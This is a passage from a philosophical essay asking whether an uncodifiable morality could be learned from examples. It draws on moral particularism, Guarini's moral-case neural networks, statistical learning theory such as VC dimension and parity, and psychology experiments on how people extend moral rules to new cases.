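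Schroeder has the stronger argument. A finite set of defaults with a fixed order of priority is a finite set of principles, and someone who has learned it has learned a pattern. A particularist could reply that the list of exceptions never ends, but a finite learner could never finish learning such a list, so it could not explain their competence with new cases.

### A similarity in the people who judge

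A reply based on McDowell's work accepts that learners pick up a similarity, but holds that it may lie in how people respond to the acts rather than in the acts themselves. Tsu gives an example from China, where people would regard an old man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents as showing filial piety. A foreign visitor could watch several of these performances and notice everything they have in common without any idea why they count as pious, because the visitor lacks the point of view from which they do.

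Jackson, Pettit and Smith could agree that a learner has to absorb a culture and still insist that pious acts share some descriptive feature. Tsu replies that such a feature may exist, but people's competence doesn't prove that it does, contrary to what the three claimed, if shared responses explain that competence equally well.

This reply also relies on a pattern. Someone who has come to share a community's reactions needs few examples, because a new outrage seems to them like the old ones. All the acts would outrage people with these reactions, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith might count that as a shared descriptive feature, since it is a fact about human psychology. But a beginner could use it only after acquiring the reactions or finding another way to predict them. We then need to explain how people acquire the reactions. Some may be innate, and people correct one another's reactions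 as they grow up. If the reactions followed no pattern either, they would be as hard to learn as the original category.

McDowell's reply is still the best considered so far, because he identifies a gap in the argument. Learning from a few cases requires some regularity that the learner is prepared to notice, but someone with different interests and feelings need not be able to see it in a list of plain facts. A category could be scattered across a space of plain facts yet compact in the space that a trained person uses. The argument from new cases therefore does not refute shapelessness, but it does refute the view that moral verdicts follow no pattern of any kind.

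### How much does a wise person have to check?

McKeever and Ridge use what people know about single cases to argue for moral principles. Leibowitz (2009) reconstructs the first stage of their argument in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*. People sometimes know that an act is right. Since they can take in only a limited amount of information, this knowledge must rest on a limited number of features, R, which one could list.

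If holism is true, features that favour an act in one case might not favour a similar act in another. In Leibowitz's example, the fact that an applicant really wants the job may be a reason to hire them for a philosophy department but a reason not to hire them as a guard at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. But something about the prison explains the difference. McKeever and Ridge conclude that a principle of this form has no exceptions: an act is right if it has feature R, nothing in the situation explains why R would fail to be a reason for it, and there are no other moral reasons.

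A principle of this kind is hedged because it mentions possible defeaters without saying what they are. To remove the hedges, McKeever and Ridge appeal to practical wisdom. According to Schroeder's account of their argument, a practically wise person who has all the facts can judge correctly in new circumstances. She could do this only if she had a fairly small number of possible reasons and defeaters to check. If so, someone could in principle write them all down.

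Leibowitz doubts that the hedged version is a real principle, because it seems to amount to supervenience, which particularists accept. The claim that an act is right if and only if it belongs to the set of right acts is equally true and free of exceptions. He adds that the philosophers who think of moral knowledge as a skilled grasp of a situation need not agree that the relevant features can always be listed.

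The hedged principle would not help anyone learn, either. Anna needs to learn from cases what sort of thing stops a loan from being a reason to return a borrowed book, but she would already have to know that before she could apply the principle.

Schroeder objects that people justifiably draw general conclusions from limited evidence all the time, as when they infer that all swans of some kind are white after seeing a hundred. He thinks it is far from clear that this requires a true hedged principle about swans. He also denies that believing in moral knowledge requires believing in a person who could judge correctly in any new circumstances. He admits that McKeever and Ridge do better when they discuss how readers respond to unfamiliar situations in fiction.

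His most important objection is that McKeever and Ridge still need to explain why moral knowledge would require a small set of reasons and defeaters when knowledge in general does not. They accept that anything can be a reason to believe anything else, and that almost anything can defeat such a reason. A detective, for example, has no short list of possible clues but can still come to know things.

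This is a strong objection to the claim that the list must be short. It is less helpful to someone who thinks there are no patterns at all, since a detective relies on regularities in the world. Muddy shoes are a clue because mud sticks to people who walk through it. A detective can make sense of a new clue by knowing what usually causes such things.

Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite stock of reasons and defeaters does not by itself explain learning. Suppose there are eight reasons and seven defeaters, each either present or absent. They can combine in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways. Someone could record the verdict for every combination in a table, so morality would be codifiable in this report's sense. But a learner who had seen a hundred entries could not predict the rest unless the table followed some pattern.

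### Guarini's network

Dancy thought artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without substantive moral rules, and this suggestion is easier to test than the others. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs match the examples. The philosopher Marcello Guarini built several networks to test this idea.

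His Moral Case Classifier has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units store the hidden units' previous values and feed them back to the hidden units, which gives the network a simple memory. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini added phrases for six motives and eight consequences, such as revenge, self-defence or the suffering of many innocent people. The network receives each case phrase by phrase and learns to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

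Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He tried giving it a target verdict only at the end of each case, and also giving it targets while the case was still unfolding. The second method worked far better, and some networks learned only that way.

After training, each case produces a pattern of activity in the 24 hidden units, which one can treat as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction of greatest variation. Guarini gave the network no information about which cases were alike, so it developed a measure of similarity while learning the verdicts.

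The separation is limited evidence about morality, because successful training would have produced it for any labels. An ordinary output unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, so whenever such a network classifies its cases correctly, a flat boundary separates them in the hidden space. The direction in which the cases vary most also separates the verdicts, which is more interesting.

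### A case on the wrong side

One group of cases comes from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect. Thomson thought you may unplug yourself, and that this supports the permissibility of abortion after rape. Guarini labelled it permissible to let another person die to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. Each combination appeared in 4 training cases and 33 test cases, and the network's classifications matched the labels in all of them.

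He then looked at one case of killing to escape a burden. It lay on the impermissible side of the main direction but was closer to the permissible cases by Mahalanobis distance, which measures a point's distance from the centre of a cluster relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. In one dimension, a point 6 units from the centre of a cluster with a standard deviation of 3 has a Mahalanobis distance of 2. If the same point is 4 units from the centre of a cluster with a standard deviation of 1, its Mahalanobis distance from that cluster is 4. By this measure, the point is closer to the wider cluster, even though the narrower cluster's centre is nearer.

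Guarini explains the mismatch by supposing that killing and freedom from a burden have opposite effects throughout the network. Freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, but the connections to the output reverse this, so that killing outweighs freedom. He supported this with two further tests. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, even though he had never trained it directly on killing with no motive or consequence. When he replaced the verb with a vector that was not in the training data, leaving only Jill's freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

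The order of the cases along the main direction also supports Guarini. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, and self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. He concludes that features contribute in a consistent direction but with varying strength. The Mahalanobis result on its own is weaker evidence, because the choice of measure affects which cluster is nearer. Guarini knew of no research on which measure fits people's judgments of moral similarity, and he was willing to switch to a better measure.

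### Does learning require default directions?

Guarini uses these results against several kinds of holism. On the most extreme kind, killing to escape a burden contributes to the verdict only as an indivisible whole. This makes it hard to explain why such a case resembles cases of killing in one way and cases of escaping a burden in another. A slightly weaker kind lets features contribute separately within each case but gives them no usual direction. Guarini argues that a learner would then have to store every case separately, like entries in a table, and could not judge a new one. In his earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also asks whether Dancy's particularism can explain why some analogies are closer than others.

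The stolen book is a counterexample to the argument about storage. Across its four cases, returning the book to Ben is right as often as it is wrong, and so is keeping it from him. Neither theft nor returning usually counts for or against an act, but someone who had learned how the two interact could apply that to a stolen bicycle. A learner can therefore generalize from a pattern in how features combine, even if no single feature usually counts one way.

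Dancy's own holism is more moderate. He accepts that features count for or against an act by default, but thinks that other features can reverse or cancel this, and that only these departures from the default need explaining. Guarini replies with a story in which a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, blocking everyone else's only way out. They might have to kill him, wound him gravely, or merely ask him to make an effort. Killing him seems morally more like wounding him than like asking him to make an effort, which would be hard to explain if saving many lives had cancelled the badness of killing him. Guarini adds that one may have to argue that killing still counts against the act, even though it does so by default.

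The cave example shows that some apparent reversals are cases of outweighing. It leaves open whether others, such as Dancy's example of pleasure taken in squashing worms, are real reversals. Guarini also describes a position between the two camps. Features might have strong general tendencies that people need in order to master morality, but too many exceptions for anyone to list in words. Moral categories would then be learnable, but people could not write them down in any usable form. He doesn't claim that his network is an example of this.

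### What Guarini's labels leave out

The directions that Guarini found may come from the labels he chose. If killing counts against an act in every training case, a successful network will treat it that way. A better test of Dancy's suggestion would include a feature that reverses, such as pleasure, which counts for an act unless it is sadistic, and would hold some of the reversals out of training. Networks with hidden units can represent a reversal, since the four verdicts about the stolen book have the same pattern as "exclusive or", a standard exercise for such networks. The test would show whether a network also applies a reversal to cases it has not seen.

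Guarini also chose the phrases, so the network never had to learn which facts were relevant, and its test cases only recombined phrases from its training cases. He acknowledges the difficulty. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no description, but someone who learns what autonomy is may suddenly see that both acts violate it. His network would need retraining on cases that mentioned autonomy. The experiment does not test the ability to notice a consideration that nobody has pointed out, which matters a great deal to particularists.

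### An agent that learns defaults

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an artificial agent that learns when reasons apply without learning a region. Reinforcement learning trains a program with numerical rewards for its actions. Dargasz adds a separate component that uses Horty-style default reasoning to determine what the rest of the program must or must not do.

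The agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People walk on the bridge and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. It can learn two defaults:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

At first the agent may have no default to rescue people and deliver its parcel while someone drowns. A moral judge then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the missing default. It learns from the same kind of feedback which default takes priority when it cannot obey both. In initial tests, Dargasz found that the agent learned its obligations this way and acted on them.

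Pushing someone off the bridge is wrong when nobody is in the water. Dargasz thinks that if rescue takes priority, pushing is arguably justifiable when the agent must do it to reach someone who is drowning. The agent can reach both verdicts with two rules and an ordering, so it doesn't need to compare cases by distance or find a boundary between them.

It does not show that anyone can learn an uncodifiable morality. Its defaults are principles, and the judge in the experiments was a program that followed rules. To handle a further exception, such as a swimmer who is in the water on purpose, the agent would need a fact it can recognize and another rule or priority.

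The judge's feedback also includes reasons. When the judge names the fact that the agent ignored, a single correction can settle how the agent treats that fact from then on. If the judge said only "wrong", the agent would have to work out which of many facts had mattered. Parents and teachers often give reasons too, so children may learn far more from a finite number of cases than they would from a list of acts labelled right and wrong.

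## How many examples would an irregular category need?

A learner who sees only labelled cases, without reasons, can still learn a great deal if they consider only a few rules. Statistical learning theory makes this precise. The rules a learner is willing to consider are the learner's hypothesis class. Someone who assumes that an act is wrong whenever its harm passes some threshold, and only has to find the threshold, has a far smaller hypothesis class than someone who would accept any pattern of verdicts.

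*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes the standard set-up. The learner sees m random cases with their correct labels and picks a hypothesis that fits all of them. Its error is the share of new cases from the same source that it classifies wrongly. Because a random sample can be unrepresentative, the learner needs both a tolerable error, ε, and a tolerable chance, δ, of exceeding it. For 5% error with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05.

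### Counting hypotheses

Suppose the class contains |H| hypotheses and one of them is correct. A hypothesis with an error above ε fits any one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m cases with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad hypothesis fits the whole sample is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this to δ or less and solving for m gives

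m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of hypotheses does not even double the number of examples.

Twenty yes-or-no features can describe 1,048,576 possible cases. An example of a simple conjunction is the rule that an act is wrong if it harms someone, that person did not consent and the agent was not acting in self-defence. A reason with a list of disablers has this form. For each feature, a conjunction can require it to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The formula gives 20 × (22 + 3), or about 500 examples.

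If the learner allows any labelling of the cases, the class has 2^1,048,576 members and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, far more than there are cases. The formula overstates how many examples are needed, but the number is still very large. A learner who memorized random cases and guessed the rest would have to see 90% of the cases to get the error down to 5%. If every case were equally likely, that would take about 2.4 million draws, because many would be repeats.

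These figures assume that the correct rule is in the class and that no label is mistaken. Without those assumptions, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bound has ε² where the simpler one has ε. About 20,500 examples are then enough to come within five percentage points of the best conjunction's accuracy.

### The cost of interactions

A weighted sum of 20 features has 21 adjustable numbers: a weight for each feature and a threshold. If pairs of features can interact, as theft and returning do in the stolen book example, each of the 190 pairs needs its own weight, which brings the total to 211. Triples add 1,140 more, for a total of 1,351. If every combination can matter, there is one weight for each possible case.

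Cover's formula gives an upper limit on how many labellings a weighted sum can produce. Putting that limit into the bound gives the entries for the larger classes in this table. The ranked defaults are lists like the one for the stolen book, in which each default depends on a single feature.

| What the learner assumes | Adjustable weights | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| A simple conjunction | – | 500 |
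| A ranked list of defaults | – | 1,500 |
| A weighted sum, no interactions | 21 | 4,800 |
| Interactions between pairs | 211 | 40,000 |
| Interactions between triples | 1,351 | 207,000 |
| Any labelling | 1,048,576 | 14.5 million |

A learner may need fewer examples than this, since the numbers hold for every possible source of cases. By these numbers, the conjunctions and the defaults need fewer examples than the atomist's weighted sum, even though they are holist rules, in which one fact can cancel the force of another. Many more examples are needed when the learner must also find out which features interact and how.

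Even then, the number of examples needed is manageable if few interactions matter. Suppose a learner knows that only ten of the 1,350 features, pairs and triples have any weight, but not which ten. By the same kind of calculation, about 2,300 examples are enough.

### VC dimension

Counting hypotheses doesn't work for graded features, because there are infinitely many places to put a threshold. Around 1970, the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure, now called the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of points that those hypotheses can label in every possible way.

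The region of well-judged criticism is a rectangle with vertical and horizontal sides. Such rectangles have a VC dimension of 4, because they can include or exclude four suitably placed points in all 16 combinations but can't do the same for any five points. Any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of five points contains all five. A learner who knows that the region is such a rectangle can draw the smallest one around the known examples of good criticism. By a bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 351 examples are then enough for 5% error with 95% confidence.

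The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which for the weighted sums above equals the number of weights. If a learner has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension, then for some category in the class and some source of cases, it has at least a one in seven chance of misclassifying at least 12.5% of cases from that source. With triples, this applies to a learner with 675 examples.

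If a class of rules can label arbitrarily large sets in every way, its VC dimension is infinite, and no number of examples is enough for every source of cases. This can happen even when the rules are very short. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of classifying a number x by whether sin(θx) is positive, where θ is the only adjustable number. For any labelling of suitably chosen points, some large θ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to fit it.

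### Convex regions can be hard to learn

The class of all convex regions in a plane also has infinite VC dimension. For any number of points on a circle, a polygon with some of them as its corners is convex and leaves out all the others. Someone who knows only that a moral category is convex in two features therefore has no guarantee that a given number of examples will be enough for every source of cases.

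The category is hard to learn when all the cases lie on the circle, because the verdict on one case can't be used to predict the verdicts on its neighbours. If the cases were instead spread evenly over a square, the smallest convex region around the known members would miss less and less of the category as examples accumulated.

A convenient spread of cases is not enough when there are many dimensions. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, prove that a learner needs at least 2^Ω(√(d/ε)) random members of a convex region in d dimensions to learn it to within error ε. The Ω stands for a constant multiple that the proof leaves open. To illustrate the growth, 2^√d is about 1,000 when d is 100 and about a million when d is 400. The difficulty remains even if the learner can choose which cases to ask about.

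De and Servedio (2019) reach a similar result in *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* for convex regions that are symmetrical about a centre, with cases drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. If the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of the number of dimensions n, no learner can beat random guessing by much more than (ln n)^(3/2)/√n, which shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added.

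Half-spaces in 100 dimensions, by contrast, have a VC dimension of only 101. Gärdenfors's cells also have a manageable VC dimension when there are few prototypes, because each cell is then the overlap of a few half-spaces. More sides allow more labellings. *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) shows that polygons with N sides can label some set of 2N + 2 points in every way. Gärdenfors argued that convex concepts should be quick to learn, but the speed comes mostly from limiting the number of prototypes.

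### A category in half a million pieces

The opposite case is a parity rule, under which an act is right if an odd number of the relevant features are present. Changing any relevant feature therefore flips the verdict. The stolen book example follows a parity rule with two features, since Anna acts rightly when exactly one of theft and returning is present. If all 20 features were relevant, there would be 524,288 right cases, and nobody could get from one to another by changing one feature at a time without passing through a wrong case.

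Yet a learner who knows that the rule is a parity only has to find out which features are relevant. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of relevant features, so the formula gives 20 × (13.9 + 3), or about 340 examples, which is fewer than for the conjunctions.

If every case is equally likely, far fewer examples are enough. Each labelled case gives one equation. For example, if a right case has only features 1, 4 and 7 present, an odd number of those three must be relevant. Twenty independent equations determine which features are relevant, and a standard method called Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. With 25 random cases, the chance of getting 20 independent equations is about 97%.

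Although no particularist thinks that morality is a parity function, the example shows that a badly scattered category can still be learnable. The convex regions likewise show that being regular doesn't guarantee that a category is learnable.

Mistakes in the labels do much more harm with parity, because one false equation can ruin the whole solution. About 14,000 examples still contain enough information to come within five points of the best parity. With 20 features, a computer can try all million possibilities, but with 200 there are too many to try. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, report a common belief that even slight noise makes the number of computing steps grow as n^Ω(k), where k of the n features are relevant. A modest number of cases can therefore be enough to learn a category in principle, even when nobody has a practical method for learning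 it.

### Why neural networks struggle with parity

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps to reduce the error on the latest examples. This works when a partly correct rule does better than chance, which is not the case for parity. Someone who identified 19 of the 20 relevant features and used the parity of those 19 would be right in exactly half of all cases.

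Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, analyse training when the examples give so little direction for changing the weights. The useful part of each training step is tiny compared with the random variation between examples, so the weights change almost at random. They prove that standard gradient descent on two-layer networks fails in this way for periodic functions, which extend parity to graded inputs, unless the number of examples grows faster than any fixed power of the number of dimensions.

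Michael Kearns showed in 1998 that no learner can find parities efficiently if it receives only noisy averages over the data. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses this result to argue that the number of examples needed is at least proportional to nᵏ, where n is the number of candidate features and k is the number of relevant ones. If ten features are relevant, doubling the number of candidates would multiply that minimum by about 1,000.

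Barzilai and Shamir point out that the account is incomplete, because Abbe and Sandon had shown that gradient descent can learn parities with a highly contrived network. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) add in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the parity of all the features is no easier for gradient methods in practice, even though there is only one such rule, so there is nothing to search for. Parities are hard to learn because of the training method as well as the lack of information.

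Including intermediate steps in training helps a great deal. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns the hidden parity when its examples include a worked calculation as well as the answer. Training then removes the steps one by one until the network gives the answer directly. Guarini's networks also did far better when they were given target verdicts while a case was still unfolding.

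### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version of the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner that sees fewer than half of the possible cases fails on some category that another learner would succeed on. This might seem to settle the matter against anyone who thinks morality has no fixed pattern.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which a learner classifies bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not from three yes-or-no features, which make eight kinds of bowl. After the learner has seen six kinds, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and none right in the last. If all four are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average.

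Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating all labellings as equally likely. They argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the cases one has seen then carry no information about the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make the same point in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, using the colour of the sky. On this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

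Still, every method that draws conclusions from data alone must favour some patterns over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard methods should be judged relative to a hypothesis class that the user supplies, and can be justified in that sense. The theorem doesn't establish which class is right for morality or imply that an irregular morality is unlearnable.

Dancy claims that, under holism, moral principles would be a "cosmic accident". If his reason is that every arrangement of verdicts is equally likely, then experience of moral cases would not help anyone judge new ones, yet Dancy thinks that experience makes people better judges. He could reply that some arrangements are more likely than others, but then he would need to explain why none of the likely ones follow principles.

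### Particularist positions as hypothesis classes

Holism requires only that some features interact, so it is compatible with a very small class. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, accepts holism but thinks that principles best explain it, and a morality of that kind could have few interactions. Dancy's later formulation, on which moral thought does not depend on principles, leaves open whether interactions are limited.

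In the stronger version that Berker criticizes, no finite formula can express how reasons combine. With 20 yes-or-no features, this is false for any morality, since a long enough table could list every verdict. It can be true only if features come in degrees or there are infinitely many of them. Even then, it does not imply that learning is hard. A weighted sum of 20 features still belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 21, even if no finite formula defines its weights.

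Berker notes that the vast majority of possible rules for combining reasons are not even quasi-additive, meaning that a reason in favour of an act does not always help its case. A particularist who places no restriction on the rule therefore allows every possible labelling of cases, and nobody could learn the right one from a feasible number of examples. Allowing only quasi-additive rules, as Lechler suggests particularists can, helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are 20 possible reasons against an act, each present or absent, and adding one never makes a wrong act permissible. If two different cases have exactly ten reasons each, neither contains all the reasons of the other, so the label of one does not constrain the label of the other. There are 184,756 such cases, and quasi-additive rules can label them in every possible way.

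The VC dimension is therefore at least 184,756, even though every reason keeps its direction. Ross's view may have the same problem, because he fixes the direction of each duty but not its weight. If nothing limits how the weights vary, atomism about direction helps a learner very little.

Particularists may also allow too many reasons. McKeever and Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) that holism combined with particularism suggests that an enormous range of considerations can be reasons. But the number of examples needed depends far more on how many considerations act together than on how many could ever be relevant. If there were 1,000 features and the correct rule were a conjunction of at most five, about 725 examples would be enough. A rule that gave a weight to every feature and every pair of features would need 500,501 weights.

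Holton's principled particularism, which holds that no finite set of principles yields every verdict, is harder to classify. One could picture it as an endless series of classes, each allowing more complicated interactions than the last. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if each class in such a series has a finite VC dimension, a learner can learn any rule in the series, but the number of examples it needs depends on which rule is correct. Nobody can therefore say in advance how many examples are needed.

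On Holton's view, none of these classes contains the complete truth about morality. But if later classes only correct increasingly rare cases, some class contains a rule with less than 5% error, and a learner could find a rule nearly as good from finitely many examples. Morality would then be learnable to that standard without being codifiable. Holton's thesis is also compatible with each new class changing the verdicts on a large share of ordinary cases, in which case morality would not be learnable to that standard.

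A learner might not need to infer a general rule. Gilbert Harman argues in *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005) that it can be reasonable to go straight from old cases to a verdict on a new one, which learning theorists call transduction. Results in statistical learning theory show that this can work better than inferring a rule first. Harman leaves it open whether people reason this way about morality. His argument supports the particularist claim that good judgment need not rest on an accepted principle. However, a learner using transduction must still favour some labellings of the new cases over others.

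All of these guarantees concern average error on cases from a familiar source, whereas particularists usually argue from unusual cases. Suppose a reason reverses in one case out of 1,000. A learner with 500 random examples has a 61% chance of never seeing the reversal, and could misjudge every such case and still have an error rate well below 5%.

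## How do people extend moral verdicts to new cases?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith took it for granted that people can apply moral terms to cases they have never met. Psychologists have studied how people do this, either by showing them some cases and then asking about others or by looking for a formula that predicts many people's verdicts. The results bear on five possibilities:

- People may give each feature a fixed weight and add up the weights. Their verdicts would then have a flat boundary.
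- They may let a few features interact, as theft and returning do in the stolen book example. A formula with some products in it would then predict better than a plain sum.
- They may compare a new case with similar ones they remember.
- They may apply rules that have exceptions.
- They may follow no stable pattern, so that nothing about a new case would help anyone predict the verdict.

### How far does a new rule reach?

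Adults often tell a child not to do something without explaining how far the rule extends. For example, a rule against breaking promises might forbid only breaking one's own promises, or also letting other people break theirs. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people settle such questions by the "size principle", which psychologists had used to explain how children learn words. Under this principle, if several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases is the most likely.

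May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides each, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. The probability of any particular sequence of such rolls is (1/6)¹² for a six-sided die and (1/10)¹² for a ten-sided one, so the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely. Similarly, if the wide rule about promises covers twice as many violations as the narrow one, each random example of someone breaking their own promise doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule, and five examples make the odds 32 to 1.

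Nichols and colleagues gave participants examples of violations and asked whether other behaviour also broke the rule. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their paper, participants who had seen only acts that caused some outcome extended the rule to similar acts, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough to produce this result. The size principle doesn't fully explain that, since one example only doubles the odds in the illustration above. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also expect new rules to prohibit acts, because most of the rules they have learned do.

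People also infer whom a rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, mention the Mbuti of central Africa, who reportedly thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. The 480 adults and 120 children they tested saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups break a new rule. Adults and children aged seven and eight used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule covered only that group. Children aged five and six tended to apply it to everyone whatever the evidence. Both adults and children inferred that the rule covered everyone more often than the statistics alone justified.

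These experiments favour rules over comparison with similar cases. Someone who judged similarity by outcomes would have treated causing a harm and failing to prevent it alike. But someone who compared cases and gave enough weight to the difference between acting and not acting would behave like the participants, so the results don't rule out comparison. In a feature space, the size principle resembles drawing the smallest rectangle around the known examples. In *Rational rules* (2021), his book on moral learning, Nichols adds that people learn to treat anything that no rule forbids as permitted. A few rules can then determine the verdict for every case in the space.

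This account explains less about exceptions, which matter more to particularists. May points out that parents forbid lying but rarely explain which lies are all right. He thinks children learn the exceptions partly from experience, by noticing that nobody punishes white lies and that such lies seldom hurt anyone.

### When may someone jump the queue?

Almost everyone knows the rule against jumping a queue and can think of exceptions. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, showed 49 people clips from 39 versions of a simple video game. Eight characters queue for water, and one leaves the queue and heads straight for it. Participants rated this from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). Every participant found it acceptable in at least some clips.

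The researchers predicted the average rating of each clip from a weighted sum of five measurements. Four described what happened when one character left the queue: the change in everyone's total time, the places others lost, the time others lost, and the change in the gap between the first and last to finish. The fifth came from simulating what would happen if all eight characters felt free to leave. The sum correlated with the ratings at .89, or .84 without the simulation.

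This favours fixed weights, but it is not a strict test, because Kwon and colleagues measured the correlation on the same 39 clips they had used to set the weights. They also did not test a model with an interaction, so it is unclear whether one would have fit better.

The simple formula also depends on a well-chosen feature. Whether everyone could leave the queue without trouble depends on how the parts of the map combine, and asking "What if everyone did that?" reduces these interactions to a single number. Extra wells are little use if only one character at a time can get through the entrance, and one large pond may be enough if everyone can reach its edge. If cases were instead plotted by the number of wells and the width of the entrance, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases would probably bend.

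People seem to be able to estimate this number for themselves. In an earlier experiment about a fishing village, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues told participants what would happen if various numbers of people used a new kind of hook (*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, 2020). Kwon and colleagues gave no such information to the people who made the moral judgments, and asked a separate group of 50 people how well things would go if everyone felt free to leave the queue. This group's answers correlated with the simulation's results at .84.

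A weight can also change sign for statistical reasons. The weight on the time that others lost was about 33 when the model included everyone's total time and about −18 when it did not. The two measurements overlap heavily, so the weight on one can depend on whether the model includes the other. The change of sign does not mean that people sometimes count delay in favour of jumping the queue.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, used 25 written scenarios about jumping the queue at a deli, at airport security and for a single bathroom. They varied how long the queue-jumper would delay the others, how much the queue-jumper and the others would gain, and how likely the situation was. Their model uses the place and the reason for jumping the queue to predict how people will evaluate the consequences, and then predicts whether they will allow the queue-jumping.

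The best version predicted 78.7% of the answers correctly, the same score as XGBoost, a standard method that can represent interactions because it combines many decision trees. A single support vector machine, which separates the two answers with one boundary, scored 71.2%. The difference, though not large, suggests that the same consequences can count differently in different settings. If the researchers divided the answers at random, the model had already been trained on other people's answers to the same 25 scenarios, which would have made the test easier.

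A more direct test of interactions used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. In *Scaling up psychology via scientific regret minimization* (2020), Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths analysed part of its roughly 40 million decisions. They started with a simple model that added up weights for the characters on each side, then improved it by adding features to cover decisions that a neural network predicted better. They found, for example, an interaction between age and breaking the law: crossing illegally counted less against children than against adults. This favours a weighted sum with a few interactions.

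### Grouping cases by how people react

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to predict verdicts on a wider range of acts. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and joining an illegal protest. Each of 101 people, most of them French or Spanish, judged 50 of the 300 scenarios by choosing "blame", "support" or "neutral", so each scenario received about 17 judgments.

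For each action, the program COMETH first groups scenarios on which people's verdicts split in similar proportions, which produced four to six groups per action. A language model then proposes short descriptions that distinguish the groups, such as "urgent need" or "from warehouses". Finally, the program learns how much weight to give each description, assigns a new scenario to the best-fitting group and predicts that group's most common verdict.

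In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH listed the scenario's features as a rural barn, late night and an armed attacker, and grouped it with scenarios that people mostly supported. But nothing in the scenario indicates that the stranger was armed. The researchers told the language model to avoid moral terms, but it may have added a fact that would justify the shooting.

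Morlat and colleagues held out two scenarios at a time and checked whether COMETH predicted the majority's verdict. It was right for 55% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the language model and the instructions. They report that this is roughly double the 30% that the same language models averaged when asked for a verdict directly.

The comparison exaggerates the gain. One of the three models, Llama 8B, failed to give any of the permitted answers between 20% and 55% of the time, and the 30% average appears to count such failures as wrong verdicts. The largest model, Qwen 80B, always gave a permitted answer. Its results for each action, across several sets of instructions, were mixed:

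| Action | Qwen alone | Qwen with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
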